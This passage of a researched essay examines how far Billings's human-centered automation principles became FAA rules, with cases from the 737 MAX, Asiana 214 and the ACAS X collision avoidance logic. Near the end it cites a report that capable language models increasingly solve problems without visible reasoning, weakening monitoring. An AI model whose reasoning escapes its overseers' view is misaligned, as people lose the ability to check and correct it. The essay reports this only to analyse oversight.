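The FAA rejected a stronger version of the rule in the notice that issued it, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The Air Line Pilots Association wanted it to require designs that kept crews actively involved in controlling the aircraft and its systems, so that they would understand the situation better and catch failures sooner. The FAA replied that requiring this for all equipment could add a significant workload. As a result, no design rule implements Billings's corollary about involvement. The FAA's answer was reasonable, since Billings himself had warned against inventing tasks to keep pilots busy.

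The FAA's advisory circular of the same title (2013) recommends displays that show what the automation is doing, what it is trying to do, and what it is going to do next. Pilots had raised two of these questions with the 1996 team in almost the same words.

The circular also exempts "automatic systems" that need little or no human interaction from the requirement for predictable behavior and intervention. This is sensible for its examples, engine controllers and yaw dampers. But designers also expected MCAS, and the thrust restoration function on Scandinavian 751, to work without the crew's attention, so a manufacturer could have claimed the exemption for either. The exemption depends on how designers expect a system to be used, but pilots most need to understand such a system when it does something the designers did not expect.

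### How a manufacturer shows compliance

Suppose a manufacturer adds a descent mode that follows a calculated path but switches to holding speed if the aircraft gets too fast. Under the circular, it would go through four steps:

1. **List the features and the crew tasks they affect.** Here the pilots have to select the mode, monitor it and notice when it switches.
2. **Rate each feature for novelty, complexity and integration with other systems.** This mode is new and depends on the autothrottle and flight management system, so it gets extra scrutiny.
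3. **Identify the rules that apply.** They would include 25.1302 and 25.1329.
4. **Agree with the FAA on how to show compliance with each rule.** The manufacturer records the result in a table of features against rules.

The manufacturer can choose from five kinds of evidence: similarity to an approved system, a description of the design, calculation or analysis, evaluations, and tests. Similarity may be enough for a cursor control copied from an existing aircraft. The new descent mode would probably need simulator sessions in which crews get a late runway change and evaluators watch whether they notice the switch. These evaluations can use equipment that differs from the final design, and FAA officials generally do not attend. The FAA acknowledges that no generic method can determine which evidence a project needs.

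This process at least makes someone ask the right questions before certification, but it is much less clear which answers are good enough. The FAA calls a system "predictable" when qualified pilots can know what it is doing and why, and have enough information about what it will do in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely. Whether a system meets that definition depends partly on the pilots. Cessna objected that pilots perceive the same equipment differently depending on what they flew before. The FAA answered that manufacturers may assume a trained and qualified crew, but the 1996 team had found that such crews often did not understand their automation.

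There is also no numerical standard, such as a minimum share of pilots who must correctly predict the next mode change. Even with one, rare surprises would be hard to find. Suppose a new mode surprises crews once in 1,000 flights. Fifty representative simulator flights would have a 95 percent chance of missing the problem (0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.95), but a fleet making a million flights a year would have about 1,000 surprises. Evaluators can improve their chances of finding the problem by testing difficult situations, as Sarter and Woods did in their experiments, but they have to think of those situations first.

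Cessna called the criteria "highly subjective" and predicted disagreements between FAA offices. The FAA replied that having no criteria caused more disagreement, and that methods would improve with experience. The FAA was probably right that the rule was better than leaving everything to a test pilot's opinion. But applying it still requires expert judgment, and in 2013 the agency was still defining the roles of its own human factors specialists.

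### Alerts and airline procedures

The FAA rewrote its rule on cockpit warnings, 25.1322, in 2010, as the 1996 team had asked. Alerts must now have an order of priority, and warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses. Designers must minimize false and nuisance alerts and give pilots a way to silence an alert caused by a fault in the alerting system if it interferes with flying the aircraft.

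That last requirement could have helped the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews, whose control columns shook with a false stall warning while they struggled with MCAS. But the FAA had exempted the 737 MAX from parts of the rule because the aircraft was a derivative of an older design. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had estimated full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

The main document for airlines is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022), an advisory circular on procedures and training. It makes each pilot responsible for knowing where the aircraft is going and for being able to fly it there by hand. It recommends that airlines identify opportunities for manual flying on scheduled flights and explain when to use automation, manual flying or a combination. It also warns against policies that deal only with automation, because they can shift responsibility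 for the flight path onto the machine.

This is close to Billings's axiom, but it came 26 years after the 1996 team asked the FAA to require clear instructions on using automation. Airlines must train pilots in these subjects, but the circular's advice on how to do so is optional. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that when the draft appeared, the FAA was still citing "vulnerabilities" in how crews managed automation.

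### What Boeing and Airbus wrote

Boeing's published philosophy, which it applied to the 777, starts from nearly the same premises as Billings's. The pilot is the final authority for the operation of the airplane, and automation is a tool to aid, not replace, the pilot. Designers should try simplicity first, then redundancy, and automation last. Systems should tolerate errors, and new technology should offer a clear advantage without harming how people and machines work together.

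Airbus's early principles focus on the aircraft. Automation must not make the aircraft less reliable or take it outside the safe flight envelope, and should let pilots use that full envelope in extraordinary circumstances. Within the normal envelope, automation must not work against the pilot's inputs unless absolutely necessary for safety. Later Airbus manuals added that the crew is ultimately responsible for safety and that automation is an additional resource.

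Both companies therefore accepted part of Billings's list. Boeing's list is stronger on command and simplicity, and Airbus's is stronger on conflicts over the controls. Neither list covers in much depth whether pilots can predict the automation, or whether pilots and automation each know what the other intends. The companies also differ on who decides when safety justifies overruling the pilot, as Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft limits show.

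A written design philosophy offers little protection unless someone checks designs against it. Boeing's philosophy called the pilot the final authority, but MCAS repeatedly moved the stabilizer against pilots' inputs. The FAA accepts a design philosophy as evidence of compliance, but in most cases it requires other evidence too.

*SE032*, a voluntary industry safety enhancement, calls for autopilots that yield to significant manual force and alert the crew when the aircraft is not responding as commanded. It is more specific than the override clause in 25.1329 and closer to what the NTSB wanted.

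### What Congress changed after the 737 MAX

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, describes several provisions that affect how pilots and automation share control:

- **Pilot response times.** A manufacturer seeking approval for a modified airliner must show that its assumptions about how fast pilots respond are realistic, using test data, analysis or other technical validation.
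- **Evaluation pilots.** Evaluations must include airline pilots with a range of experience.
- **Alerting.** The FAA may not certify a new airliner unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first.
- **Modified designs.** The FAA must write new rules that consider how a change affects the whole aircraft and limit what manufacturers can add under an old certificate. It must also consider a date after which a certificate could no longer be amended.

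The first provision matters most for Billings's principles. Manufacturers had often treated a prompt, correct response from the crew as a safeguard, and the Act requires evidence that crews will respond this way.

Implementation has been slower than Congress wanted. The Act set a December 2022 deadline for the rules on modified designs and safety assessments. That same month, Congress exempted aircraft from the alerting requirement if their manufacturers had applied for certification before the Act. The exemption covered the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10. In exchange, Congress required MAX aircraft to get an additional check on angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings. The FAA made safety management systems mandatory for manufacturers in April 2024 and revised its general rules on system safety that August. The FAA told a House committee that Congress had extended several of the Act's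 provisions.

The two main rules on pilots and automation have not changed. The text of 25.1329 in force in June 2026 dates from 2006, and the text of 25.1302 in force in August 2026 dates from 2013. In late 2025 the FAA still listed its 2013 guidance on 25.1302 as active. The Act may have changed how strictly officials apply these rules, but outsiders can't easily tell, because manufacturers and the FAA settle most of the details in private.

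### Where the principles stand

The table covers Billings's main principles and the 1996 recommendations most directly related to them. "Binding rule" means that a rule exists, though not every airliner necessarily meets it.

| Principle or recommendation | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot creates no hazard when overridden | Binding rule | 25.1329 (2006) |
| Pilots informed of modes and failures | Binding rule | 25.1329 (2006), 25.1322 (2010) |
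| Predictable behavior, with a way to intervene | Binding rule | 25.1302 (Europe 2006, US 2013) |
| Designs help crews manage errors | Binding rule | 25.1302, but the method of checking is guidance |
| Automation monitors the pilot | Binding rule | Only for particular dangers, such as terrain |
| Automation shows its intentions | Guidance | Circular on 25.1302 (2013) |
| Airlines explain when to use automation | Guidance | AC 120-123 (2022) |
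| Standard controls, modes and names | Guidance | Mainly labels and symbols |
| Autopilot disconnects under force | Voluntary practice | *SE032* and manufacturers' own designs |
| Pilots can exceed envelope limits | Voluntary practice | Boeing's soft limits, but not Airbus's hard ones |
| Design keeps pilots actively involved | Not adopted | The FAA declined to require it in 2013 |
| Automation knows pilots' intentions | Not adopted | No general design rule |

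One of the 1996 team's smaller recommendations was to give FAA staff a guide to the agency's scattered human factors rules. The Volpe Center, a government research center, produced such a guide about two decades later and described it in *Composing the Go-To Human Factors Guide for Flight Deck Enhancements* (2017).

### Cost or vagueness?

One explanation for the partial adoption is that change was expensive and older designs were exempt. New design rules do not normally apply to aircraft already in service, and a type certificate usually remains valid indefinitely. A modified design can keep its old rules if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the new rules would cost more than the safety gain is worth. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 under a type certificate dating from 1967. Boeing applied for approval before 25.1302 took effect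 in the United States, so the American rule did not cover the MAX. The A320 also predates both main rules, and Airbus has kept building new versions of it.

The other explanation is that the principles were too general to certify against, a difficulty the 1996 team had expected. Regulators still adopted the phrase "predictable and unambiguous" despite its vagueness, but the requirement is hard to enforce because a manufacturer and an FAA office have to work out what it means for each design.

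In 2000 the FAA required airlines to install an improved terrain warning system, and gave them until 2005 to fit it to older aircraft. It could include older aircraft because this was a rule about operating aircraft, not about certifying new designs. Exempting the existing fleet is therefore a choice, and regulators have been willing to make airlines pay for equipment when they could name a device and the accidents it would prevent. They can't require predictability in the same way, because it isn't a device that an airline can install.

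Cost does not fully explain the delay either. The FAA concluded that 25.1302 would add no costs, because manufacturers already met the European version or intended to. Garmin disputed this, saying that few applicants had truly complied with the European rule and that those who tried had found it expensive. But if the FAA believed its estimate, it had little economic reason to wait seven years after Europe. Slow rulemaking and low priority seem more likely explanations. In the Federal Register notice for the autopilot rule, the FAA calculated that the benefits would justify the costs if the rule prevented seven accidents in 34 years, and admitted that the rule might not have prevented the earlier accidents.

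The exemptions probably explain more of the gap in today's fleet than the vagueness of 25.1302 does, because the 737 and A320 families are so common. The vagueness will matter more as newer designs replace them. Regulators could make the rule more specific by adding measurable tests, such as how many pilots notice an automatic mode change within a set time, in situations the manufacturer did not choose. These tests would not catch every design that could surprise a pilot, but inspectors would have grounds to reject designs that failed.

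## Has the record improved since?

Airline flying has become much safer since 1996. It is harder to say whether crews and automation work together any better, because accident rates depend on many other things and nobody has measured the problem consistently. The most thorough attempt to find out, published in 2013, described many of the weaknesses that the 1996 team had described.

### What the 2013 review examined

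An FAA rulemaking committee and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government-industry partnership, set up the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group to update the 1996 report. Abbott, Sarter and Woods served again, with people from Airbus, Boeing, several airlines and a pilots' union. The group sent its report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, to the FAA in September 2013. The committee released it that November, according to AIN's *Flight Deck Automation Group Publishes Recommendations* (2013).

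The 1996 team had mostly collected examples. The new group used larger and more varied samples:

- 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, with official reports finished by July 2009
- 734 confidential reports that pilots and others had sent to NASA's reporting system, mostly from 2002 to 2007
- records of 9,155 ordinary flights, which trained observers had watched from the cockpit
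- interviews with 11 airlines, six manufacturers and a training organization

Small teams read each accident and incident report and recorded the errors and automation problems it described. Team members had to agree on each entry. They relied on what the investigators or pilots had written and did not reanalyze the events.

| Problem | Accidents | Major incidents | Confidential reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
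| Pilots were out of the control loop | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| Automation did something unexpected or unexplained | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Programming was difficult and slow | 12% | 5% | 24% |

In 15 of the 26 accidents (58 percent), reliance on automation had reduced the pilots' awareness of what the aircraft was doing. About 60 percent of the confidential reports involved an error in using the flight management computer. The figure for choosing the wrong mode is less certain, because the main text gives 27 percent of accidents, which would be seven, but an appendix says the group found only two such errors.

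The group picked these events because they involved control of the flight path, so the percentages do not measure how often automation contributes to accidents in general. The percentages also depend on what investigators chose to examine, which varies between countries.

The observed flights are useful because they show what happens when nothing goes wrong. Pilots failed to check each other's inputs or actions in almost 60 percent of the accidents, more than twice the share on ordinary flights. This suggests cross-checking matters, although investigators probably look harder for mistakes after a crash than observers do on a normal flight. Observers rated crews' handling of automation as poor or marginal in about 10 percent of climbs and 12 percent of descents. Crews caught and dealt with about half of their automation errors before anything else went wrong.

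Billings's argument for keeping pilots in command lacked any count of the trouble that pilots prevent, and the observations also partly fill that gap. Equipment malfunctions occurred on about 20 percent of ordinary flights, and crews routinely managed them. Most of these malfunctions would not have caused a crash, so we still cannot say how many accidents pilots prevented.

### Finding by finding

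The cover letter counts 29 findings, though the report numbers only 28. They overlap heavily with those of 1996:

| Subject | 1996 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode awareness | A concern on every aircraft studied | Confusion still common | Little |
| Programming the flight computer | A source of surprises | Errors persist across age groups and cultures | Little |
| Manual flying | Some pilots had lost confidence | Errors in over 60% of accidents studied | Possibly worse |
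| Terrain | Crews lost track of it | Much lower risk of hitting it | Better |
| Airlines' automation policies | Often unclear | More airlines have one in writing | Better |
| Air traffic control | Late changes overloaded crews | Late changes still overload crews | Little |
| Human factors in design | Specialists came in late | Earlier at most manufacturers | Better, unevenly |
| Regulators' expertise | Few specialists | More expertise, but not enough | Better |
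| Standard controls and displays | Wide variation | Wide variation | Little |
| Safety data | Little sharing | Much more data, with limited access | Better |

The 2013 group also raised a newer concern about "information automation", such as tablets that calculate landing distances. This software can mislead pilots who do not know its assumptions.

Most of the clear improvements are in organizations and equipment, while the problems at the controls changed less. To improve mode awareness, manufacturers had redesigned some displays so that pilots would read the active mode from the main screen, and some airlines had pilots call out every mode change. Yet trouble with modes still contributed to more than 40 percent of the poor or marginal ratings for automation in climbs and descents. Correct callouts did not reliably prevent confusion, and the crews who avoided it had usually worked out in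 advance what the automation would do. This suggests that predictability matters more than reading the display aloud.

Pilots were still learning the automation on the job. Abbott said in 1996 that they needed about a year to become competent. In Holder's 2011 survey for Boeing, which the working group cites, 62 percent of pilots said they needed three to 12 months of airline flying to feel comfortable with the flight management system, and only 25 percent said their training had prepared them adequately. ACT ARC (2017), an FAA advisory committee on airline training, was still asking airlines to develop procedures for automation that disengages unexpectedly.

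The evidence on manual flying is weaker than the table may suggest. Almost every group the reviewers interviewed mentioned a possible decline in skill, but few could support it, because airlines do not usually collect data on manual skills.

The review also found no simple relationship between incidents of a given type and accidents of that type, which undercut the 1996 team's hope of measuring safety by counting the precursors of accidents. Almost 60 percent of the confidential reports described aircraft straying sideways from their route. These reports peaked around late 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced departure procedures that relied on the flight computer, and dropped after the airports suspended them. The peak reflected this change in procedures, so it would have been a misleading measure of cockpit design.

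The review also could not test the new design rules, because it used accident reports finished by 2009. The FAA had revised its autopilot rule only in 2006, and it did not adopt the rule on predictable equipment until 2013.

### Asiana 214

Two months before the group delivered its report, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

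The NTSB's *Operational Factors* shows how the crew lost automatic control of their speed during a visual approach on July 6, 2013. The pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel, but did not call out the change. The set altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. To stop it, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled speed.

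In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed. The 777's autothrottle adds thrust in most modes if the aircraft gets too slow, but not in HOLD. At Nagoya, too, the active mode had lacked a protection that worked in most others. The Asiana pilots now had to control the speed themselves, and the aircraft kept slowing with its engines at idle.

The NTSB put most of the blame on the crew. It found that they had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, failed to monitor their speed and waited too long to abandon the landing. It also found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot had contributed, because Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described them adequately.

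Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to watch the speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it and that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to do so. KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. The design criticism is more persuasive because people whose job was to evaluate cockpits had seen the risk too, whereas one crew's mistake alone might reflect more on that crew than on the aircraft.

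The crew's failure to monitor airspeed was still serious, because airspeed is among the most basic things a pilot checks on an approach, and checking it did not require understanding HOLD. The accident therefore supports the NTSB's decision to address both the crew and the automation. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* reports that the board asked for more manual flying at Asiana, better training on the 777's automation, a review of the automation's design, and a better warning of low speed and thrust. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said good design meant "minimizing surprises and uncertainties" as well as maximizing reliability.

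### Safer with each generation

The worldwide accident rate, which was stuck at 2 to 3 per million departures in 1996, has since fallen. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). At the old rate, the same number of flights would have produced about 77 to 116 accidents. The comparison is rough because the two rates may be based on different definitions of an accident.

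Deaths rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, mainly because of two crashes, so one year's total is a poor measure of the trend. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says no airliner had an in-flight loss-of-control accident in 2025.

Airbus sorts jet airliners by technology in *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*. The first two generations had dials and increasingly capable autopilots. The third, from the early 1980s, added electronic displays and flight management systems. The fourth, which started with the A320 in 1988 and includes the Boeing 777 and 787, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection.

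Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for fourth-generation aircraft, or one in 25 million flights. In the report's two most recent editions, the same average for third-generation aircraft was between 0.12 and 0.14, or one in 7 or 8 million.

The differences are larger for particular kinds of accident. In *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, Airbus reports that fatal loss-of-control accidents were 91 percent less common in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation aircraft, and that fourth-generation aircraft had none in the last decade. Crashes in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into terrain were 87 percent less common in the third generation than in the second.

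### What confounds the comparison

Airbus credits the drop in terrain crashes to electronic displays, flight management systems and terrain warnings together, and it is impossible to tell from its figures how much each contributed. Regulators also required airlines to add terrain warning systems to older aircraft, so the warnings were never limited to one generation of cockpit.

Comparing third- and fourth-generation aircraft over the same ten years rules out some causes other than design, because both had access to the same advances in air traffic control and simulator training. But they did not necessarily fly for the same airlines or on the same routes. If better-funded airlines buy newer aircraft and also spend more on training and maintenance, the newer aircraft will look safer than their design alone would make them.

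The way aircraft are grouped into generations also affects the result. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation because it lacks full fly-by-wire controls, so its two crashes count toward that generation's accident rate, although it is newer than most fourth-generation types. The Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, belongs to the fourth generation, but Airbus left it out because investigators had not yet determined the cause. Including it would raise the fourth generation's rate only slightly. Counting aircraft damaged beyond economic repair biases the comparison against older aircraft, because their low resale value makes the same damage less likely to be worth repairing.

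Airbus has an interest in the answer, since its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, but it acknowledges that regulation, safety culture and training contributed. The working group also credits more reliable engines, better procedures, collision warnings and shared safety data.

Even a fair comparison would not isolate how well crews and automation interact. Much of the success in preventing loss of control is probably due to envelope protection, which acts directly on that danger by limiting or discouraging what the pilot can command. The Airbus figures also cannot settle Billings's argument for soft limits, because they group Airbus aircraft with hard limits and Boeing aircraft with soft ones.

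Airbus also classifies accidents by what happened to the aircraft, such as a loss of control or a runway overrun. Any of these could happen because a crew misunderstood a mode. The absence of fatal loss-of-control accidents in fourth-generation aircraft is therefore no evidence that mode confusion has disappeared.

### How much credit for human-centered design?

The Flight Safety Foundation's task force found that poor interaction with automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20 percent of the approach and landing events it studied from 1984 to 1997. If the same share applied to all accidents, and better design and training had since prevented every accident in that share, accidents would have fallen by a fifth. This is a rough upper limit on the reduction that better interaction with automation could explain.

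CAST, however, reported that by 2007, nine years after its founding, the fatality rate in US commercial aviation had fallen by 83 percent. Better interaction could explain at most about a quarter of that fall (20/83). This estimate is crude because it mixes data on accidents with data on deaths, and a sample of landings with all flying. But the real share is probably well below a quarter, since the 2013 review found that many of the interaction problems remained.

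Human-centered design looks more successful if we include everything Billings wanted, such as automation that monitors the pilot. Terrain warnings do this very effectively, and counting them would give his principles a substantial share of the credit for safer flying. But US airliners had to carry an earlier form of these warnings long before he wrote, so their success supports the principle without showing that his work caused it.

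Accident rates may also hide a benefit. Between 1996 and 2013, crews came to use flight management systems for more of each flight, on more complicated routes. Observers found that only about one flight in ten followed the plan originally entered in the computer. If crews used the automation more and changed its instructions often, a steady number of errors per flight could mean fewer errors per use, though nobody has shown that this happened.

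A better test would compare how often crews at the same airline misunderstand the automation on aircraft certified under the newer rules and on older aircraft. Cockpit observers already record many of the relevant errors, but the airlines own the records, and outsiders need their permission to use them.

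## Do the principles hold for automation that learned its behavior?

In the accidents described so far, the automation followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could usually find out why it acted that way. In 1991 Billings expected artificial intelligence to reach the cockpit slowly. He said nobody yet understood the limits of its promise, and he thought manufacturers would accept it only after long trials in less safety-critical settings. He wanted it to start with non-critical functions, such as managing the information in electronic libraries.

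Billings also thought that decision-making systems should probably not be adaptable, because pilots must be able to predict them. He acknowledged that captains already fly with inexperienced copilots who learn on the job, but thought a captain would have less confidence in a machine whose workings were less clear. He warned that more intelligent automation would have a wider range of behavior, making it harder for pilots to tell when it was working improperly.

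His concerns apply differently to three kinds of learned automation:

- **A frozen model.** Engineers train it and then fix it before installing it. The same inputs normally produce the same action every time.
- **A model that keeps learning in service.** Its experience changes it, so the same inputs may produce a different action next month.
- **A general language model used as an assistant.** It answers questions in ordinary language, for example about a manual. Engineers may have frozen it too, but they can't list every question pilots will ask, and its answer may depend on the wording.

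Billings's objection to adaptability applies most directly to a model that keeps learning. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* distinguishes automatic systems, which repeat predefined actions, from autonomous ones, which learn and become less deterministic over time.

### How ACAS X gets its logic

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a useful test case because its developers have published a lot about it. It is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry. TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line and uses handwritten rules to decide whether to advise a climb or a descent.

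In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, and TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other crew. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) adds that TCAS produced many nuisance alerts as traffic grew, and that the effects of changing any of its rules could be hard to foresee. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one revision with only a few changes took nearly six years.

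The designers of ACAS X wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave and assigned a penalty to each undesirable event. A computer then found the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, so the designers did not write rules for choosing it.

The airliner version describes a situation with five quantities: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they would be too close horizontally, and the advice already in force. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random and that pilots vary in how quickly they respond. It assigns a very high penalty to a near collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and a much lower penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing advice.

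The computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backward. For each situation *s* and piece of advice *a*, it calculates

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best advice from then on. The sum covers every possible next situation. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system can't be sure exactly where the aircraft are, so once a second it averages the table's costs over the situations it might be in, weighted by their probability, and chooses the advice with the lowest average cost.

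This can lead to unexpected behavior. Suppose another aircraft is approaching at the same altitude and, to use invented numbers, the system assigns a penalty of 1 to an alert, 20 to a reversal and 1,000 to a near collision. If it alerts now, there is a 10 percent chance that it will choose the wrong direction and have to reverse, so the expected penalty is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. If it waits a few seconds, there is a 60 percent chance that the aircraft will drift apart and need no alert, but waiting adds a 1 in 2,000 risk of a near collision. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.4 × 1 + 1,000/2,000 = 0.9, so the system waits. When less time remains and waiting would add a 1 in 200 risk, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 5.4 and the system alerts.

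Kochenderfer and colleagues found such a delay in a simplified version of the logic. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS does not wait this way.

ACAS X is a borderline case of learned automation, because the computer optimized a model people had specified instead of learning directly from recorded flights. But nobody wrote the resulting behavior, so pilots and engineers have much the same problem predicting what it will do.

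### What evaluators and pilots made of it

Holland and colleagues describe how the developers adjusted the airliner version over 15 months, producing nine versions of the logic. They measured collision risk in millions of simulated encounters and replayed more than 100,000 real ones that had triggered TCAS alerts.

All nine versions had a lower simulated collision risk than TCAS, but the first reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS did. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also advised pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54 percent more often. Pilots are reluctant to climb toward an aircraft above them, even when that is the safest choice.

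The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. They added what was effectively a handwritten rule because repeated reversals might confuse pilots. The final version reversed its advice about a third as often as TCAS, advised about half as many altitude crossings, and had a 59 percent lower simulated collision risk.

The logic also did badly in some situations because its designers had not modeled them explicitly. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, a 2012 version gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The designers later made a separate table for those approaches.

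Katz and colleagues report that pilots also tried the system in two flight tests, with 279 scripted encounters in total, and gave important feedback on the alerts. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States then led to changes in the traffic warnings and the tracking of other aircraft. These tests are good evidence about whether pilots find the alerts acceptable, but not about whether pilots can predict them.

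EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers computer simulations of encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, using a standard model of how pilots respond. ACAS X gave about 60 percent fewer instructions to maneuver than TCAS. The safety benefit over TCAS was 16 to 24 percent when pilots followed the advice, and about 47 percent when one pilot did not, as happened at Überlingen.

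The simulations also showed behavior that could surprise a pilot used to TCAS. ACAS X gave an instruction in only 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS. The aircraft in the remaining encounters were converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety. But a pilot who sees another aircraft very close and hears nothing may think the system has failed. ACAS X also did not give a traffic warning at least five seconds before the instruction in 104 simulated encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS. EUROCONTROL recommended covering both differences in training.

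FlightGlobal reported that European law now allows aircraft to fly with the airliner version, which gives pilots familiar displays. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), versions for other aircraft, such as drones, were not yet approved to operate in Europe.

Researchers have also tested these newer versions in simulators. The drone version can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* had 16 participants respond to its alerts and guidance. Smith (2023) gave helicopter pilots alerts from the rotorcraft version, with varying levels of automation. A direct test of predictability would stop the simulator just before an instruction and ask pilots what they expected to hear. Comparing their answers with the system's actual advice would show which situations they misunderstood.

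### When a neural network replaces the table

The drone version's table was too large for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) therefore trained a neural network to approximate it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training set those numbers so that the network's outputs came close to the costs in the table. In simulation, the compressed version performed as well as the original. Splitting the table among several small networks made the calculation about as fast as looking up the answer.

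Engineers can read a table's entry for any situation, but the numbers inside a network do not correspond to particular situations. Small errors in the network's output may also change the advice. If the table scores a climb at 3.0 and a descent at 3.2, where lower is better, an error of 0.15 in each could reverse their order. The reversal would do little harm by the table's own measure, because the two choices are almost equally good. A large error in a rare situation could be dangerous and still barely change the network's average accuracy.

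Researchers have therefore developed methods to prove that a network behaves correctly in every situation within a given range. Katz and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying level, one below the other. A verification tool can check that the network on the upper aircraft will always advise it to climb.

These proofs depend on their assumptions, and someone has to choose what to prove. An expert on TCAS might have required an immediate alert whenever another aircraft approached at the same altitude, which would have ruled out the useful delay that the optimizer found.

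Engineers could check the network that replaced the table against the table itself, but they may have no such reference for a network that learns by trial and error in simulation. This method, called deep reinforcement learning, avoids dividing the situations into a table, but Katz and colleagues warn that it is often brittle and needs careful tuning to be safe.

### The principles, one at a time

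The table gives a judgment on each principle for the three kinds of learned automation. "Substitute" means the principle's purpose still applies, but designers or airlines need a different way to achieve it.

| Principle | Frozen model | Model that keeps learning | Language model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Carries over | Carries over, with a complication | Carries over |
| Involvement | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
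| Information | Substitute | Substitute | Substitute |
| Monitoring | Substitute | Substitute | Substitute |
| Predictability | Substitute | Fails | Fails for open questions |
| Knowledge of intent | Substitute | Substitute | Partly carries over |

The principle of **command** applies whether the automation's behavior was programmed or learned. In an airliner, ACAS X advises and the pilot flies, although procedures give ACAS X's instructions priority over a controller's. A problem arises if a system learns from each override as if it were a correction. One crew might delay a descent for an unusual reason, and the next crew might then get a late descent without knowing why. Engineers would have to review such changes before they reached other pilots.

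The principle of **involvement** also applies, but pilots may get less practice. A 60 percent cut in instructions to maneuver is welcome, but it means crews will respond to fewer of them in service. Bainbridge argued that better automation can increase the need for training for this reason, so airlines would have to provide more practice in simulators.

**Information** about the aircraft's state is as useful as before, but the automation's choices are harder to explain. Billings wanted explanations that made sense to pilots. ACAS X chooses an instruction because its expected cost is lower than that of the alternatives, and knowing this would not help a pilot. A display can instead show the consequences of the advice, such as the vertical speed to fly and the separation it should produce.

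A language model can write a fluent explanation that does not describe what produced its answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so reading a model's reasoning is becoming a weaker way to observe what it is doing.

**Monitoring**, as Billings described it, relies on pilots noticing when automation departs from its normal behavior. That is difficult if they can't work out what it should do. Even advice that looks obviously wrong may be correct. In the simplified logic that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, a pilot below another aircraft is sometimes told to climb because there is too little time to pass beneath it.

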